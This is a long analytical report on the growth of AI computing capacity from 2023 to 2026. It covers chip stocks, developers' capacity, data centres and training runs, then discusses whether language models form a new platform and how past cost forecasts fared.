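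Spending and better chips together explain the current rate. The largest cloud companies have increased their capital spending by about 70 percent a year, and the computing speed a dollar buys has grown 49 percent a year. Combined, these give growth of about 2.5 times a year (1.7 × 1.49). Better chips account for about 43 percent of this growth, compared with about a quarter of the growth in training compute. This estimate is approximate because capital spending also pays for buildings and power equipment.

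### How the stock follows sales

The stock of AI chips grows each year by whatever chip makers sell, so

growth factor of the stock = 1 + (this year's sales / last year's stock)

When sales growth slows, the stock keeps growing faster than sales for a while, because the chips sold during the surge are few compared with current sales. Suppose chip makers sell 1 unit in the first year, then 6, 15 and 37.5. The stock is then 1, 7, 22 and 59.5 units, so it grows by factors of 7, 3.1 and 2.7, approaching the factor of 2.5 by which sales grow each year after the second.

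The real stock has followed this pattern. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the stock at about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. It tripled that year, and additions were 2.7 times those of 2024. The values for 2024 and 2025 below follow from these three figures, and those for 2023 come from Epoch AI's quarterly estimates.

| Year | Sold during the year | Stock at the end of the year | Growth of the stock |
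|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.3 million | 1.6 million | |
| 2024 | 4.9 million | 6.7 million | About 4 times |
| 2025 | 13.3 million | 20 million | 3 times |

The stock grew 2.6 times in the year to mid-2026, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Its growth rate has therefore fallen for two years and is now close to the growth rate of sales. It could have fallen this far even if sales had grown 2.5 times a year throughout.

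Epoch AI's series leaves out chips from before 2022, but this hardly matters because about nine tenths of the capacity sold by the end of 2025 dated from 2024 or 2025. The delay before new chips start working matters more. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months. A delay of one quarter would mean that about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025, while a delay of two quarters would reduce that to about 12 million.

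### OpenAI's capacity

OpenAI is the only leading developer that has disclosed its total capacity over several years. It gave the figures in gigawatts (GW) of electrical power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts them into H100-equivalents.

| End of year | Power | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 | about 500 |
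| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 | about 640 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1,743,000 | about 920 |

Computing capacity grew about 17-fold in two years, while electrical power grew 9.5-fold. The remaining factor of 1.8 comes from chips that do more computation per watt.

The conversion assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) allows about 1,450 watts for each H100, including its share of the server and other equipment. A newer GB200 needs about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100s, so a megawatt supports about 690 H100s, or enough GB200s to equal about 1,210 H100s.

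Because of rounding alone, the 17-fold growth could really be anywhere from 14-fold to 23-fold, since a disclosed 0.2 GW could be anything from 0.15 to 0.25 GW. Epoch AI also sees a 10 percent chance that OpenAI's figures include cooling and other building equipment, in which case its computers used less power than those figures.

Epoch AI checked its result against OpenAI's cloud bills, which were reportedly $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Dividing spending by rental prices gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, nearly the same as the power method, and 506,000 at the end of 2024, about a third more than the power method. Capacity grew by a factor of 3.2 in 2025 on the spending method and 4.5 on the power method, so OpenAI's size is better known than its growth rate. The power figures are the better evidence because OpenAI disclosed them for specific dates,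 whereas the rate of spending at year end has to be estimated from annual totals.

Both rates are higher than the 2.7-fold growth in chip sales that year. OpenAI's share of all capacity sold to date rose from about 6 percent to 9 percent, according to the power method.

### Five companies compared

The other leading developers have disclosed less, and the estimates for them mostly have wider ranges. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, which count the chips each company used for research, training and inference (running finished models).

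| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 |

OpenAI may not have been the largest, because its range and Google DeepMind's overlap almost completely. Google owns far more chips than OpenAI uses, but it rents many to cloud customers and uses others for work such as recommending videos. Nobody outside Google knows exactly how many are left for DeepMind. Meta's range is wide for a similar reason. SpaceXAI has the narrowest range because most of its chips are in two well-documented data centres in Memphis.

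The main evidence for Anthropic's capacity is a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW, about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity. A rival's estimate is not ideal evidence, and Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025 was only 42 percent of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, and many of its chips are cheaper ones from Amazon and Google, which could explain the lower bill. The number of chips at Anthropic's sites also supports the estimate. Amazon's Indiana campus for Anthropic held about 470,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, a Mississippi site probably had another 200,000, and Anthropic rented many more chips elsewhere.

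The growth rate of Anthropic's computing capacity is much less certain than its size. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had 209,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, which would mean its capacity grew 5.7 times in 2025. But the 2024 estimate is based on spending and the 2025 estimate on power. Anthropic's reported spending grew only 2.7 times from 2024 to 2025.

### Spending in 2026

Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's spending is quadrupling each year and OpenAI's is tripling. According to the article, Anthropic's costs for compute and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a yearly rate of close to $40 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 total. OpenAI probably still spends more than Anthropic,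 although the $50 billion is a plan for the whole year and the $40 billion is extrapolated from one quarter.

Spending growth usually understates growth in computing capacity because each dollar buys more computing every year. In early 2026 it overstated that growth, because demand pushed up the hourly price of renting a chip by about 30 percent. A developer that doubled its spending at those prices got only 54 percent more chip time (2 / 1.3). Long contracts at older prices would reduce the effect.

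Companies also rent capacity from their competitors. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceXAI's first Memphis data centre, Colossus 1, and part of the second. The estimates for the end of 2025 therefore no longer show which company uses which chips.

### The largest data centre

The capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. The record holder has changed several times.

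| Date | Data centre | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google, Papillion | 80,000 |
| September 2024 | xAI, Colossus 1 | 100,000 |
| June 2025 | Anthropic and Amazon, New Carlisle | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Microsoft, Fairwater Atlanta | 370,000 |
| March 2026 | Anthropic and Amazon, New Carlisle | 690,000 |
| May 2026 | Meta, Prometheus | 760,000 |
| By November 2026 | SpaceXAI, Colossus 2 | 1,500,000 |

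Epoch AI published the seven-month figure in June 2026, before Colossus 2 took the record. Colossus 2 in November 2026 had 15 times the capacity of Colossus 1 in September 2024, 26 months earlier, which is still a doubling about every seven months. Colossus 2 now has nearly as much capacity as OpenAI used in total at the end of 2025.

The record for power has grown more slowly than computing capacity, doubling every 10 months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Capacity grew by a factor of 3.3 a year and power by 2.3, so capacity per watt must have grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year.

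Pilz and colleagues found slower growth in an older series, with leading AI supercomputers doubling in speed every nine months from 2019 to early 2025. Growth may have sped up, but the two series also measure different things. Pilz and colleagues averaged over many machines and used 16-bit speed, while the newer series follows only the record holder and uses 8-bit speed. The newer series also jumps each time a new machine takes the record, and it covers little more than two years.

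The data centres Epoch AI knows of would not keep up the current pace. It expects the largest one planned for January 2028, Meta's Hyperion, to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents, but another 14 months at the recent rate would take the record to 6 million. Epoch AI's list could be missing a larger site, since its 86 sites cover only about 44 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. However, a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so a larger site for that date would probably already be under construction, and satellite pictures and building permits would make it hard to hide.

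### Why GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5

More capacity did not always lead to larger training runs. Each new generation of OpenAI's GPT models had used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before, but GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year. OpenAI did not publish the training compute for either model. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) calls the decrease very likely and attributes it to a change in how developers train models.

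Training has two stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. In post-training, developers shape how it behaves and reasons, for example by having it attempt problems and rewarding correct solutions. Until 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, developers found ways to use much more post-training to improve a model's reasoning. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer reach the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training.

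In Epoch AI's illustration, a model like GPT-4.5 costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training give the same overall performance, cutting the total from $202 million to $22 million. The tenfold saving in pre-training is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies with the test used to measure performance.

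OpenAI chose to expand post-training because tripling a $2 million stage costs another $4 million, while tripling a $200 million stage costs another $400 million. Epoch AI judges that tripling post-training improved models at least as much as tripling the larger stage would have.

OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. But larger models are slower to run during post-training, so every experiment takes more time and compute. The methods also need large sets of suitable problems, which take time to write. Rivals were gaining on OpenAI, and Anthropic's models were better than OpenAI's at programming. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model and released the result.

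GPT-5 was not necessarily cheaper to develop, because training compute covers only the final run. OpenAI's projected spending on compute for all research and training rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. The definition of training compute is also becoming less clear. If a large model writes the examples used to train a smaller one, some of the large model's training compute should arguably count toward the smaller model's total.

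By one estimate, developers were increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, a stage that cost $2 million would cost $200 million eight months later, as much as pre-training, and tripling it would no longer be cheap. Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than both GPT-5 and GPT-4.5, unless developers ran short of good data or problems to train on.

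### The largest known training runs

OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, but there is too little public evidence to test that prediction. Epoch AI noted in May 2026 that it had little data from after early 2025 on the training of closed models, which companies keep on their own servers. In mid-2026 the largest training run on Epoch AI's list was still that of Grok 4, which had come out a year earlier. It used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and cost around $500 million.

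Grok 4 used about 25 times as much compute as GPT-4, a growth rate of 4 times a year over the 28 months between them. If nobody had trained a larger model by November 2026, the rate since GPT-4 would be only 2.4 times a year. If compute had instead grown 5 times a year after Grok 4, the largest run by then would have used more than 4 × 10^27 FLOP. The long-run rate of 5 times a year is well supported up to early 2025, but the data after that fit either a continued trend or a marked slowdown.

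Developers have the hardware to stay on the trend. Colossus 2's chips have a combined 16-bit speed of about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s. If all of them worked on one model for 100 days at 35 percent utilisation, the training compute would be

1.5 × 10^21 × 0.35 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 4.5 × 10^27 FLOP

or nine times Grok 4's. But companies have other uses for their chips. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, and most of its research compute in 2024 went to experiments instead of final training runs. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and training in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they divide their compute, which would make estimates like these less dependent on leaks.

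The largest models have also not always been the best. In the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most of the leading models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than 3 times its training compute. This means that training compute for these models grew by at most about 1.6 times a year. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more, but did not clearly outperform its competitors. The fivefold rate describes the models that used the most compute, and for a while training compute grew much more slowly for the most capable models.

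### Capacity for running agents

Companies increasingly use their chips to run agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks such as writing and testing a program. Li estimates that the world's capacity for this work grew by a factor of 4.6 in the year to mid-2026, while raw 8-bit computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6. The same amount of raw capacity could therefore run about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier.

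Raw capacity is a poor measure of how fast a chip can run a language model, because reading from memory is often the limit. The model produces one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's active weights from memory. If a model has 100 billion active parameters of one byte each, and the chip can read 4 trillion bytes a second, reading the weights takes 25 milliseconds, so one user gets at most 40 tokens a second. The arithmetic for each token takes about 200 billion FLOP, which an H100 at peak 8-bit speed could finish in a tenth of a millisecond, leaving the arithmetic circuits idle for the rest of the time.

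Operators make better use of a chip by serving many users together, since the chip can then read the weights once for all of them. But the chip must also store a record of each user's earlier text, the KV cache, to avoid processing that text again at every step. Agents build up long records as they read files and check their own work. If each agent's cache takes 5 billion bytes and the chip has 50 billion bytes free, it can serve ten agents at the same time, and doubling its arithmetic speed would not raise that number.

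Fast links between chips let several chips share one copy of the model's weights, which leaves more memory for caches. Agents reuse most of their earlier text at each step, so operators send each new request to the chips that already hold its cache, or move the cache to where they need it, according to the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. When the fast memory is full, operators move caches to slower memory, and they have to move them back quickly enough not to delay the agent.

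Nvidia reports that its GB300 system, which links 72 chips, can run up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the older H200. The test replays recorded programming tasks and requires a minimum speed for each agent. The related GB200 is rated at only about 1.8 times the H200's speed per watt for 8-bit arithmetic. Nvidia sells the system, and the 20-fold figure is a maximum for one model and one required speed, so the typical gain is probably smaller. The world's total capacity has also grown by much less, because it includes many older chips.

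Li's estimate relies on the Inference Performance Index, which Epoch AI published only in November 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI built the index because inference can improve much more than raw speed suggests. The reasoning is sound, but a new index and one year of growth are not enough to establish a trend.

*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many agents the hardware produced over the following two years could run. It starts from expected memory shipments, because the supply of memory limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. The estimate is tens to hundreds of millions of agents with the most capable current models, or billions with cheaper ones. The choice of model changes the estimate more than several years of growth in chip sales would.

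## Language models as a new platform, 2022 to 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within two years Microsoft's executives were calling AI the next platform shift. They attributed the shift to growth in computing power, as earlier executives had done with the personal computer. In *Microsoft Build 2024*, a May talk to developers, Nadella (2024) said that scaling laws were driving AI as Moore's law had driven the information revolution. He said that Moore's law meant a doubling every 15 or 18 months and that AI was "doubling every six months", without specifying what was doubling in AI.

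Nadella and Spataro (2024) presented AI in the Berlin *AI Tour Keynote* as the fourth platform shift of Nadella's career, after the personal computer, the web, and phones with cloud computing. In his Bangalore *AI Tour Keynote* the following January, Nadella (2025) called Moore's law the one fundamental force of his 35 years in technology. He recalled that Bill Gates used to show Microsoft's staff the trends for processors and memory and tell them to fill the new hardware with software.

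### What doubles every six months

Nadella has attached the six-month figure to several quantities. For each one, the table gives the closest available measurement.

| Speech | What was doubling | Closest measurement | Measured doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Not specified | Training compute of notable models | 5.9 months |
| October 2024 | Performance per dollar per watt | Price of GPT-4 and its successors | About 4 months |
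| November 2024 | Performance | Length of task a model can complete | 7 months, later 3.6 |
| January 2025 | Capacity | OpenAI's total computing capacity | About 6 months |

Nadella's number most likely comes from the growth of training compute. *Microsoft Build 2024 Updates* (Sato, 2024), a slide deck about the May conference, includes Epoch AI's chart of training compute on a slide titled "Scaling laws". The chart shows growth of 4.1 times a year in the deep learning era, or a doubling every 5.9 months. If Nadella showed the same chart on stage, his claim was accurate for training compute.

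Performance is harder to check because it has no natural unit. A model that scores 90 percent on a test cannot double its score. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50 percent success rate, based on how many hours a skilled person would need. METR first estimated that this length doubled every seven months. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a forum post from early 2026, estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, and predicts that it will slow. METR published the measure only in March 2025, so Nadella cannot have based his claim on it.

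In his Berlin speech, Nadella also proposed "tokens or performance per dollar per watt" as a new currency for countries and societies. Taken literally, this measure would give a data centre twice as large half the score, because it would produce twice the tokens for twice the money and twice the power. Nadella presumably meant output per dollar and output per watt separately. Improvements in chips alone would not have doubled either of them in six months.

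Press reports changed the claim further. In *Ignite Keynote*, Nadella (2024) spoke of "performance", but the headline of Computer Weekly's *Microsoft Ignite* changed this to "capabilities". In the May speech, he told developers that Microsoft had added 30 times the power of one particular supercomputer to its cloud in six months. CRN's *Microsoft Build 2024* (2024) shortened this to adding "30 times the supercomputing power", which a reader could mistake for thirtyfold growth of the whole cloud.

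### Suleyman's version

Suleyman, who now works at Microsoft, specifies more clearly which quantity grew. In his April 2026 essay, he says training compute rose a trillionfold, from 10^14 FLOP for early deep learning models in 2010 to more than 10^26 FLOP for the largest models of 2025. That is growth of 6.3 times a year, somewhat faster than the 5.3 times a year that Epoch AI measured for the ten largest models from 2010 to 2024. His figure is higher partly because his starting point is low.

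Suleyman also compares Moore's law with the time needed to train BERT, a Google language model that engineers use as a speed test. Training took 167 minutes on eight Nvidia V100 chips in 2020 and 5.5 minutes on eight H100s in 2023, a thirtyfold gain, while Moore's law predicts a threefold gain over three years. But the V100 came out in 2017 and the H100 in 2022, and over those five years Moore's law predicts nearly a sixfold gain. The actual gain is still much larger, thanks to circuits built for matrix arithmetic, lower-precision numbers and better software.

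Suleyman's second comparison with Moore's law is weaker. Using 256 H100s instead of eight cut the time by another factor of 16.5, but that speedup took 32 times as many chips, and Moore's law is about how much fits on one chip.

### Scaling laws and Moore's law

A scaling law relates the quality of a model's predictions to the resources that went into training it. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so better predictions mean a lower loss. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss *L* falls as a power of training compute *C*:

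*L* = *a* × *C*^(−0.05)

where *a* is a constant. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a fall of 11 percent. The next tenfold increase lowers it by another 11 percent. Researchers at DeepMind later added a floor to the formula, because no model can predict text perfectly.

The formula contains no dates. It gives the benefit of more compute, not the year in which anyone will have more compute. Moore's law is a trend over time. To get from a scaling law to a yearly rate of progress, a forecaster has to add a growth rate for compute:

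- If compute grows 5 times a year, loss falls about 8 percent a year.
- If compute grows 1.41 times a year, as under Moore's law, loss falls less than 2 percent a year.

Both results follow from the same scaling law. Nadella conflated scaling laws with the pace of progress in Bangalore when he described capacity doubling every six months and added, "That's really what the scaling laws were." A scaling law could still hold if progress stopped because developers ran out of money for larger training runs.

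In his November 2024 speech he also said, correctly, that scaling laws and Moore's law are both empirical observations, not laws of physics. He welcomed the debate at the time about whether scaling had stopped working, and pointed to a newer scaling law for the compute a model uses while it answers. OpenAI's o1 model, for example, solved harder problems when it produced more reasoning before its answer. This kind of scaling adds to the cost of every request, whereas a developer pays for training once.

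A software company also cannot work out what to build from a model's lower loss. OpenAI began offering GPT-3 to developers in 2020 but released ChatGPT to the public two and a half years later, after training its models to follow instructions and building a simple chat page for them. Similarly, personal computers had been on sale for two years before VisiCalc gave offices a reason to buy them.

### Hardware against algorithms

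Better training methods let a developer reach the same loss with less compute. Suleyman writes that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halves about every eight months, which matches a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of about 2.8 a year.

Combining this with the growth in spending and in chips' price-performance gives the growth in "effective compute", the amount a developer using the old methods would have needed:

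3.5 × 1.49 × 2.8 ≈ 15 times a year

On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for 47 percent of that growth, better algorithms for 38 percent, and better chips, the factor that most resembles Moore's law, for 15 percent.

The split assumes that the three factors are independent, but research from 2025 casts doubt on that. Hans Gundlach and colleagues began with an earlier finding that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient from 2012 to 2023. They removed the period's main innovations from small models one at a time to measure how much each had helped. Together, those innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and others in the literature added less than another tenfold.

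Much of the missing gain depended on scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and the older LSTM networks, which process text one token after another, at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with compute. They extrapolated that pattern and could explain a gain of nearly 7,000 times, most of it from the switch to transformers.

If the result holds, a company that had kept its training runs small would have missed most of the algorithmic progress of those years. This would resemble what Sherry and Thompson found in ordinary software, where a better algorithm saved more computation on larger problems. Nadella made a related point when he credited the transformer with using parallel hardware efficiently. The result depends on extrapolation, though, and mainly concerns one change in network design, so later improvements may behave differently.

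Some estimates are much higher. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests that the compute later models need to match an earlier one falls sixtyfold each year. A commenter objected that this result came mostly from Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Because such models are easy to match with less compute, the sixtyfold figure may describe how quickly followers catch up with them, but it is a poor estimate of how fast the best methods improve.

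### The price of a fixed level of ability

Users see these gains as lower prices. Nadella said in May 2024 that GPT-4 had become 12 times cheaper and 6 times faster since its launch 14 months earlier. That price drop works out to a factor of about 8.4 a year. Better chips explain only a small part of it, because computing speed per dollar grew about 49 percent a year on average from 2023 to 2025. Most of the drop must have come from more efficient models, better software for running them, or lower profit margins. The comparison also includes GPT-4's successors, which were different models.

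Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the price of reaching a given test score had been falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test and the score. For GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions, the factor was 40. Suleyman cites only the top of the range, writing that some costs fell by "up to 900x on an annualized basis". A price that falls thirtyfold in six months has that annualized rate, but it may not keep falling that fast for a full year.

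Even the slowest of these declines is much faster than any in the history of hardware. Under the two-year rule, the cost of a given computation falls by a factor of 1.41 a year, so a ninefold fall takes more than six years. But most customers don't keep paying for the same level of ability. Many move to newer models, and agents use many more tokens than a chat does. If the price per token falls tenfold and a task takes 100 times as many tokens, the task costs ten times as much.

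### METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic

Evidence from late 2026 suggests that models can improve faster without faster growth in training compute. Anthropic let METR's staff examine internal data and interview about 15 employees over 11 weeks. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, which increasingly does research work at Anthropic.

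The main measure is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many test scores. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to tests than its rivals' are.

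Outsiders cannot check much of this. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models and free tokens.

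Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump, at Anthropic's Mythos model, followed by progress at the old rate. He thinks this reading is much harder to defend once unreleased internal models are included. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggests that Mythos might have benefited from an unusually large increase in training compute. METR can judge this better because it saw Anthropic's training compute figures.

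But a company also uses compute for experiments, which training compute leaves out. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR's 80 percent gives AI too much credit for this reason. Researchers with faster assistants have more ideas to test, so Anthropic had a strong incentive to buy more compute for testing them. Tadepalli uses a model in which

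software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

where labour includes work by AI. With research compute held fixed, doubling progress takes about 3.5 times as much labour (2^(1/0.55)). If research compute doubles as well, twice the labour is enough. After allowing for the growth in Anthropic's research compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50 percent.

The exponents are assumptions, so the exact share is no more certain than METR's estimate. Tadepalli's objection is still strong, because Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year. There is better evidence that progress sped up than there is for either estimate of the cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as others. Reasoning models arrived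 with heavier post-training and more compute for each answer, so Epoch AI cannot isolate one cause.

### A platform that began with the most expensive computers

At the May 2024 conference, Microsoft's chief technology officer credited Moore's law with making the personal computer cheap and powerful enough for nearly everyone to have one (Scott, 2024).

Language models started at the expensive end of the computer market, unlike the small, cheap machines that find new uses under Bell's law. The leading models run in data centres full of costly chips, and the cost of the largest training runs has risen. People reached the models through phones and personal computers they already owned, much as early users of the web did.

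The price of a request arguably now limits adoption the way the price of a machine once did. Training Grok 4 cost roughly $500 million, which comes to $5 per user if spread over 100 million users. Nobody has to buy a $2,495 Macintosh before trying the software. As requests get cheaper, developers can put models into products where they would once have been too expensive, just as cheaper chips could go into more kinds of device.

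This reply is convincing for simple requests to a fixed model, but less so for the newest models and for agents, where use per customer has grown along with efficiency. A personal computer also cost its owner almost nothing to run after the purchase, whereas a company that builds on someone else's model pays for every request, and the provider can raise the price.

GPT-3 took more than 600,000 times as much training compute as AlexNet, a little over 19 doublings. A developer who spent the same as the AlexNet team and relied on Moore's law would have had to wait until about 2051 to train it. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 because chips had improved at neural networks faster than Moore's law and, above all, because it could pay for thousands of them. Computing power was necessary for this shift, more clearly than for the web, but the timing also depended heavily on investors.

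Microsoft has also tried the older approach of making the personal computer the platform. In May 2024 it introduced Copilot+ PCs, with chips that run small language models locally. Nadella compared their programming tools to Win32, the interface developers used to write Windows programs. A program that uses a local model has no charge per request and can work offline. But the most capable models still need far more memory than an ordinary personal computer has.

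ChatGPT also differed from earlier platforms in its first users, who already had a computer or a phone. Minicomputers and microcomputers began with people the older machines did not serve. Nadella's best counterexample is a farmer in rural India who, in January 2023, used his voice and GPT-3.5 to ask about subsidies he had heard of on television. Speech could bring in people who find ordinary software hard to use, but one story does not show how many such people there are.

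### Signs that capacity limits products

Cheaper requests can spread the new platform only if providers have enough chips to serve them. Computer buyers have long been able to count on paying less for the same machine the next year, but chip rental prices rose 30 percent in early 2026. Todd points out that compute prices would be expected to rise if algorithms improve quickly compared with the supply of chips, because each chip can then do more valuable work. At the time, he wrote only that prices "might be trending up".

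Suleyman writes that demand from AI has also caused a worldwide memory shortage that affects the cost of new smartphones, with increases of "up to 200%". He does not make clear what rose by that much. It is hard to believe that whole phones tripled in price, so the figure more likely refers to the price of the memory inside them.

The new platform is competing for parts with the devices people use to reach it. The personal computer and the phone eventually had the opposite effect, because their large markets funded cheaper chips that other products could use. Demand from language models may likewise make memory cheaper once manufacturers have built more factories.

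Higher prices show that demand exceeded supply, but not that companies withheld products for lack of chips. Anthropic's decision to rent data centres from a competitor, SpaceXAI, is more direct evidence of a shortage, because a company is unlikely to depend on a rival if it has all the capacity it wants.

### Does AI meet the definition of a platform?

AI meets the definition only if developers write most new software for it. Microsoft's *Accelerating the AI Platform Shift* reports Scott's statement that AI may be the "most important tech platform shift that's happened in our lifetime", and it describes a new set of programming tools for AI. Microsoft sells those tools and the computing power they run on, so its description should be checked against what developers do.

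Many developers use AI to write software. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 47 percent of developers used AI tools every day, and Alphabet reported in 2026 that AI generated half of Google's new code. These figures don't show whether language models are a new platform, because most of that code could still run on phones, web browsers and ordinary servers. A program written for a language model as its platform would stop working if the model were removed.

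At the Berlin event, Spataro demonstrated a program of the second kind, an agent that the consulting firm McKinsey had built to handle emails from prospective clients. The developers wrote its instructions in ordinary language. When an email arrives, the agent picks out the important details, finds a suitable partner in a skills database and drafts a message to that person. In one case the partner had left the firm, so the agent passed the problem to a human manager. Microsoft said the agent had cut the time needed to take on a client by 90 percent in trials.

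Models also spare developers work that used to be necessary. In a transcript from Microsoft, an executive recalled spending six months reading papers and writing complicated code for a first machine-learning program. Developers who build on an existing model can skip that work, although deciding what customers need is still just as hard. Platforms have traditionally offered this kind of saving, as Windows did when it spared programmers from writing their own code to draw menus.

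A sceptic could argue that a language model is a component of the cloud platform, not a replacement for it. Nadella's own remarks in Berlin support this. He said that someone building ChatGPT would begin with ordinary cloud servers, and that ChatGPT keeps its users' sessions in a conventional database. The McKinsey agent also relies on email and a database that existed before it. On this view, AI will become a standard feature of software, as a mobile version did. According to CRN, Sam Altman made that comparison at the May 2024 conference, saying that a few years after the rush to phones, nobody called themselves a mobile company any more.

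Altman's example can also support the opposing view. Companies stopped calling themselves mobile companies because phones had succeeded so completely. Much of the software on those phones also depended on data centres, which shows that a new platform can depend on older ones without replacing them.

Compatibility is a more serious difficulty. Buyers of personal computers could expect their old programs to work on a new one, but a new version of a model may respond differently to the same instructions. Nadella advises developers to keep moving to the latest model, test each one on their own tasks, and make switching easy. Microsoft's catalogue includes models from OpenAI, Meta and Mistral for this purpose. If developers can switch models easily, the lasting platform may be the tools around the models, where a customer's data, permissions and connections to other systems accumulate.

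By 2026 AI had interfaces, tools and some software that depended on them, but nobody has shown that most new software does. More than 50,000 organizations were using Microsoft's AI services by May 2024, but that number includes small experiments as well as finished products. A count of new programs that cannot run without a model would be much better evidence.

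## Forecasts to 2030 and how earlier forecasts fared

New software can depend on language models only if companies keep adding the computing power to run and improve them. Researchers have asked since 2018 how long that growth can last, and some of their answers are now old enough to check.

### A trend that would have outgrown the US economy

*AI and Compute*, a January 2022 report by Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), estimated the cost of continuing to double training compute every 3.4 months, the rate OpenAI had reported in 2018. It used Google's rental price for its AI chips, about $450 per petaflop/s-day if the chips always ran at full speed. On that trend, a model trained at the end of 2021 would have needed just over a million petaflop/s-days and cost more than $450 million.

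| Date | Cost of the largest training run on the trend |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | $3.5 billion, as much as the National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory |
| May 2023 | $13.25 billion, as much as the search for the Higgs boson |
| October 2024 | About $450 billion, the Apollo programme's yearly share of GDP applied to today's economy |
| June 2026 | More than the GDP of the United States |

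Even if the amount of computation a dollar buys doubled every two years, the cost would still pass US GDP in May 2027. Halving the price offsets only one doubling of compute, and compute doubles every 3.4 months on this trend.

An estimate based on chip supply gave a similar date. Lohn and Musser estimated that data centres received about 35 million AI chips a year. By December 2025, a single model on the trend would have needed every chip in every data centre for three years. Ten times as many chips would have delayed that date by only a year. They concluded that the trend would break within two or three years, and "certainly well before 2026".

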